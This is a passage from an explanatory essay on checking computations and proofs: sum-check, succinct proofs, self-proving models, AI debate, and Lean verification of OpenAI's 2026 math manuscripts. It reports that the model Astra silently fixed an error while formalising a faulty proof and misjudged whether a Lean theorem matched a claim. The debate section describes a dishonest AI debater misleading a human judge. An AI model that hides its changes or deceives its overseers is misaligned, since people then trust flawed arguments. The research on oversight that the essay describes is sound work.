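1. The prover leaves x open, adds up g over the four combinations of y and z, and sends the result, 16x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total: 1 + 17 = 18.
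2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. Since 16 × 5 + 1 = 81, the prover is now claiming that g(5, y, z) adds up to 81 over the four combinations of y and z.
3. The prover leaves y open and sends 21y + 30. The verifier checks that 30 + 51 = 81, and picks y = 3. The claimed total for g(5, 3, z) is now 93.
4. The prover sends 3z + 45. The verifier checks that 45 + 48 = 93, and picks z = 10, which gives 75.
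5. The verifier works out g(5, 3, 10) from the original formula. It is 30 + 30 + 15 = 75, so she accepts.

Suppose the prover had instead claimed a total of 19. To pass the check in step 1, the prover would have to send a false expression, such as 17x + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the verifier has at most a 1 in 101 chance of picking a value of x where the false line agrees with the true one. If she picks any other value, the prover has another false total to defend. The same happens in the next two rounds, and at the end the verifier calculates the true value herself. She therefore accepts a false claim with a probability of at most 3/101. With a 20-digit prime in place of 101, the risk is negligible.

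The protocol saves the verifier no work with three variables, because she could add up the eight numbers herself. With 50 variables she would have to add about 10^15 numbers, but the protocol takes only 50 rounds and one evaluation of g.

We can use this to check that a logical formula has no solution. We turn the formula into arithmetic by replacing "not x" with 1 − x, "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. The result is 1 for every combination that makes the formula true and 0 for every other, so the total is the number of solutions. A prover who convinces us that the total is 0 has shown that there are none, without a 200-terabyte certificate. (The prime must be larger than the number of combinations, because otherwise another total could look like 0.)

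The prover still has to do the whole sum, which may take exponential time. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum used sum-check to build a protocol in which the prover also runs in polynomial time. It applies to computations that can be split into many parallel parts, with few steps that have to wait for earlier ones.

### Succinct proofs

A succinct proof is a short file that the prover makes from the record of a whole run. Anyone can check it later without asking the prover questions. The best-known kind is the SNARK.

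The prover writes the program's rules as equations between polynomials, which hold everywhere only if every step of the run is correct. Different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points; two different lines, for example, meet at most once. So one wrong step makes the equations fail almost everywhere, and a verifier who tests a few random points will almost certainly notice. Before the test, the prover fixes her data by publishing its fingerprint. The test points are calculated from that fingerprint, so she can't choose points where the equations happen to hold.

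Such a proof needs no second prover and no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. It relies on cryptographic assumptions, since a prover with unlimited computing power could forge a proof.

Woodcock and colleagues stress that the verifier checks whether the prover carried out a given computation, not whether the algorithm is any good. Suppose a company proves that its neural network, with certain parameters and a certain prompt, wrote "the output is 6,765". The proof is excellent evidence of what the network wrote, but it doesn't show that the program prints 6,765. To show that, we need a succinct proof about a run of the program itself.

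Making the proof takes far longer than the run. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang described zkLLM, a system that could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The proof was less than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 Wenjie Qu and colleagues presented zkGPT, which could prove a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. The runs themselves take about a second or less on a good graphics processor. Both systems keep the model's parameters secret, which takes extra computation.

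Memory can be as much of an obstacle as time. In their 2026 paper on secret proofs that a formula has no solution, Karthikeyan and colleagues ran an existing system on 510 standard cases with 32 gigabytes of memory. The system ran out of memory on 290 of them.

### Training a model to prove its answers

We could train a model to prove that its answers are correct, instead of proving that the model ran correctly. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed this in 2024, in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. Accuracy on a test measures how often a model is right, but not whether a particular answer is right. A *self-proving* model gives an answer and then tries to convince a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is sound, which means that any model, however it was trained, has only a small probability of convincing it of a wrong answer.

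One experiment used greatest common divisors. Suppose the model outputs 4 as the greatest common divisor of 12 and 64. It also outputs −5 and 1, which satisfy −5 × 12 + 1 × 64 = 4. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 4 divides both 12 and 64. Any number that divides both 12 and 64 must also divide −5 × 12 + 1 × 64, which is 4, so no common divisor can be larger than 4.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to give only the answer, and it was right more than 99% of the time. When they also trained it on examples of accepted proofs, it gave a correct answer with a valid proof about 60% of the time. Further training, which rewarded the model when the verifier accepted, raised this rate to about 78%. The rate was highest, over 95%, when the training examples included the intermediate steps of the calculation.

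So the model often knew the answer, in the sense of getting it right reliably, before it could prove it. Someone who needs one particular answer may still find the model with the 78% success rate more useful than one that is right 99% of the time without proof, because she can tell which answers to trust. But the method needs a verifier for the question family, and greatest common divisors have an unusually convenient one.

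### Debate

We may not be able to write a verifier for questions that call for human judgement. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested letting two AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge. As in a trace dispute, each debater has a reason to find the other's mistakes, and the judge only has to check the small point on which they end up disagreeing.

They showed that, in theory, perfect debaters could lead a judge with limited time to the right answer on very hard problems, but an honest debater might need exponential time to play perfectly. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially more. These protocols assume the answer comes from a computation the honest debater can carry out, some steps of which require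 a person's judgement. The debaters argue about the record of that computation, and the judge settles only a small part of it.

Debate has a problem when the honest side can't work through the whole argument. Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that N, a 600-digit product of two large primes, is prime. She divides the possible divisors up to the square root of N into a million ranges and says of each that it contains no divisor. One of these statements is false, but she doesn't know which. Her opponent knows from a fast test that N isn't prime, but he can't find the false statement without factoring N. If the rules require him to point to it, he will almost certainly lose.

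(A judge could run the fast test too, but for most questions no such test exists.)

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with a protocol called prover-estimator debate. One debater breaks her claim into parts, and her opponent gives each part a probability. She then picks a part and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In our example, her opponent could say that each range has a one in a million chance of containing a divisor. These chances add up to one expected divisor, which contradicts her claim. To win, she would have to show where his estimates are wrong, which she can't do without factoring N either.

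The guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion. Long exact calculations seem unlikely to be stable, because a slight doubt about each of many steps can leave little confidence in the result, as we saw with models that follow programs step by step. The new protocol therefore looks more promising for arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence than for the output of a long program.

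### What a Lean check establishes

A mathematical proof is also a kind of certificate, and software such as Lean can check it if it is in a formal language.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean.

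Lean checks every inference in a formal proof. A file that passes can still contain a gap, because an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing argument or add an axiom. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, describes a stricter check for proofs submitted to its platform. The platform supplies the statement to be proved, so nobody can quietly change it. It accepts only three standard axioms and runs each check in a fresh environment without internet access.

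If a proof passes such a check, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless Lean has a bug. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose we want to prove that RSA-2048 isn't prime, and we write "some number greater than 1 divides RSA-2048" but forget to add that the divisor must be smaller than RSA-2048. Lean will accept a one-line proof, because RSA-2048 divides itself.

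Experts often make subtler mistakes of this kind. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains statements from 50 papers in a leading journal, which people translated into Lean and reviewed by hand. AI models audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another 7 cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The dataset paper also reports that contributors to FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, have made 511 corrections to statements that didn't match their intended meaning.

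### What reviewers have found in OpenAI's manuscripts

In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches of this kind in 201 of OpenAI's main results. One manuscript claims that a certain two-dimensional geometric object exists. The Lean theorem is a single line that relies on definitions elsewhere in the project, none of which requires the object to be two-dimensional. Lean has therefore confirmed a weaker result than the manuscript claims.

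OpenAI acknowledges this omission in its notes on the project. But when Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's model Astra to compare the claim with the whole project, it wrongly classified the two as matching. Shen and colleagues' own tool had picked out the 24 definitions and statements that mattered from 4,550. Their review is preliminary. An AI model made the assessments, and Shen and colleagues mostly compared the theorems with descriptions in the Lean files, without checking those descriptions against the manuscripts.

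*What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists 38 of the 372 families and labels 19 as having a Lean proof of the headline result. In the two whose coverage it describes as inspected, the Lean proof covered only part of the claims. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) independently compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than they would have been without them, compared with 13% in Lean's main library, which people wrote. The extra length makes the proofs harder to learn from but no less valid.

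The written argument can also be wrong even when the Lean proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². Astra corrected the mistake without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the Lean file compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

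They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI had announced it separately in September. One bound in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and so proves something weaker. They claim only that the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper's proof, not that the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

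This would hardly matter for the output of a program, because we want a correct answer and don't mind which proof supports it. Mathematicians also want to reuse a proof's ideas and intermediate results, so they need the written version to be right.

More than half of the main results had no Lean proof. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. Lean wouldn't have accepted a proof that depended on that error. OpenAI also revised 14 others and says its own audit found the problems (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*).

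Human review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent advocate of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

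### Knowing a theorem from a machine's proof

Suppose a Lean proof passes every check and its formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, but the proof is too long for anyone to read. Do we know that the theorem is true, or are we just trusting a machine?

Philosophers have argued about how to check a claim to know a program's output since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem. It says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Appel and Haken showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. They then used a computer for more than a thousand hours to show that it couldn't contain any of them. Nobody could check the computer's work by hand.

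Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could in principle survey a proof, checking that each step was right. Tymoczko imagined a community on Mars with a brilliant mathematician called Simon. Simon's early proofs convince everyone, but he later announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. We have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have that Simon is, but our evidence comes from physics, engineering and experience. On his view, we know the four colour theorem, but our knowledge is partly empirical.

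Paul Teller replied in 1980 that being able to survey a proof lets us find out that it is a proof, but isn't part of what makes it one. Computers have changed how we check proofs, but mathematicians had changed their methods of checking before. Other critics pointed out that a long proof on paper also depends on fallible things, such as the reader's memory and concentration, and that mathematicians have always used results they never checked.

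Burge took this further in 1998, in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*. He holds that we are entitled to accept what a source presents as true if we understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. We don't first have to gather evidence that the source is reliable. We need our eyes to read a theorem on a screen and memory to follow a long proof, but on his view neither is part of what justifies our belief. So someone who learns the four colour theorem from a computer can know it *a priori*, meaning that her justification doesn't rest on observation.

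Burge's account fits program A's output well. A reader who followed our argument about last digits knows the output for herself, and a friend she tells can know it too. The account is harder to apply to a source that often states falsehoods fluently, because we have a reason to doubt it.

Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey argued in 2024, like Burge, that Appel and Haken's program can give us a priori knowledge, because it automated steps that mathematicians already understood. Nobody can say what kind of reasoning produced a large neural network's answer, so they think we can't get a priori knowledge in the same way from a network that only outputs the claim that a theorem is true. But they think we can if we attach a proof checker that automates human methods of checking, even if the network is completely opaque and its proof is too long to read.

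Because of their position, it matters a great deal that checkers are small and well understood. But a checker verifies only the formal statement, so a person still has to read that statement and the definitions behind it, or trust someone who has. This is manageable for the four colour theorem because its statement is short. Georges Gonthier completed a proof in Coq in 2005, so anyone with some training can read what Coq has verified and run the check again.

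Most people who say they know the theorem have never done this. They rely on testimony, as Pars did when he memorised a product, and we don't normally deny that they know it. Their knowledge depends on whether somebody in the chain of testimony has checked the proof and whether they would hear about a mistake.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a mathematical framework that physicists use to describe particles. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee members "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before they release it. For now, the public cannot run the proof through a checker, and its only known reviewers have not yet vouched for it.
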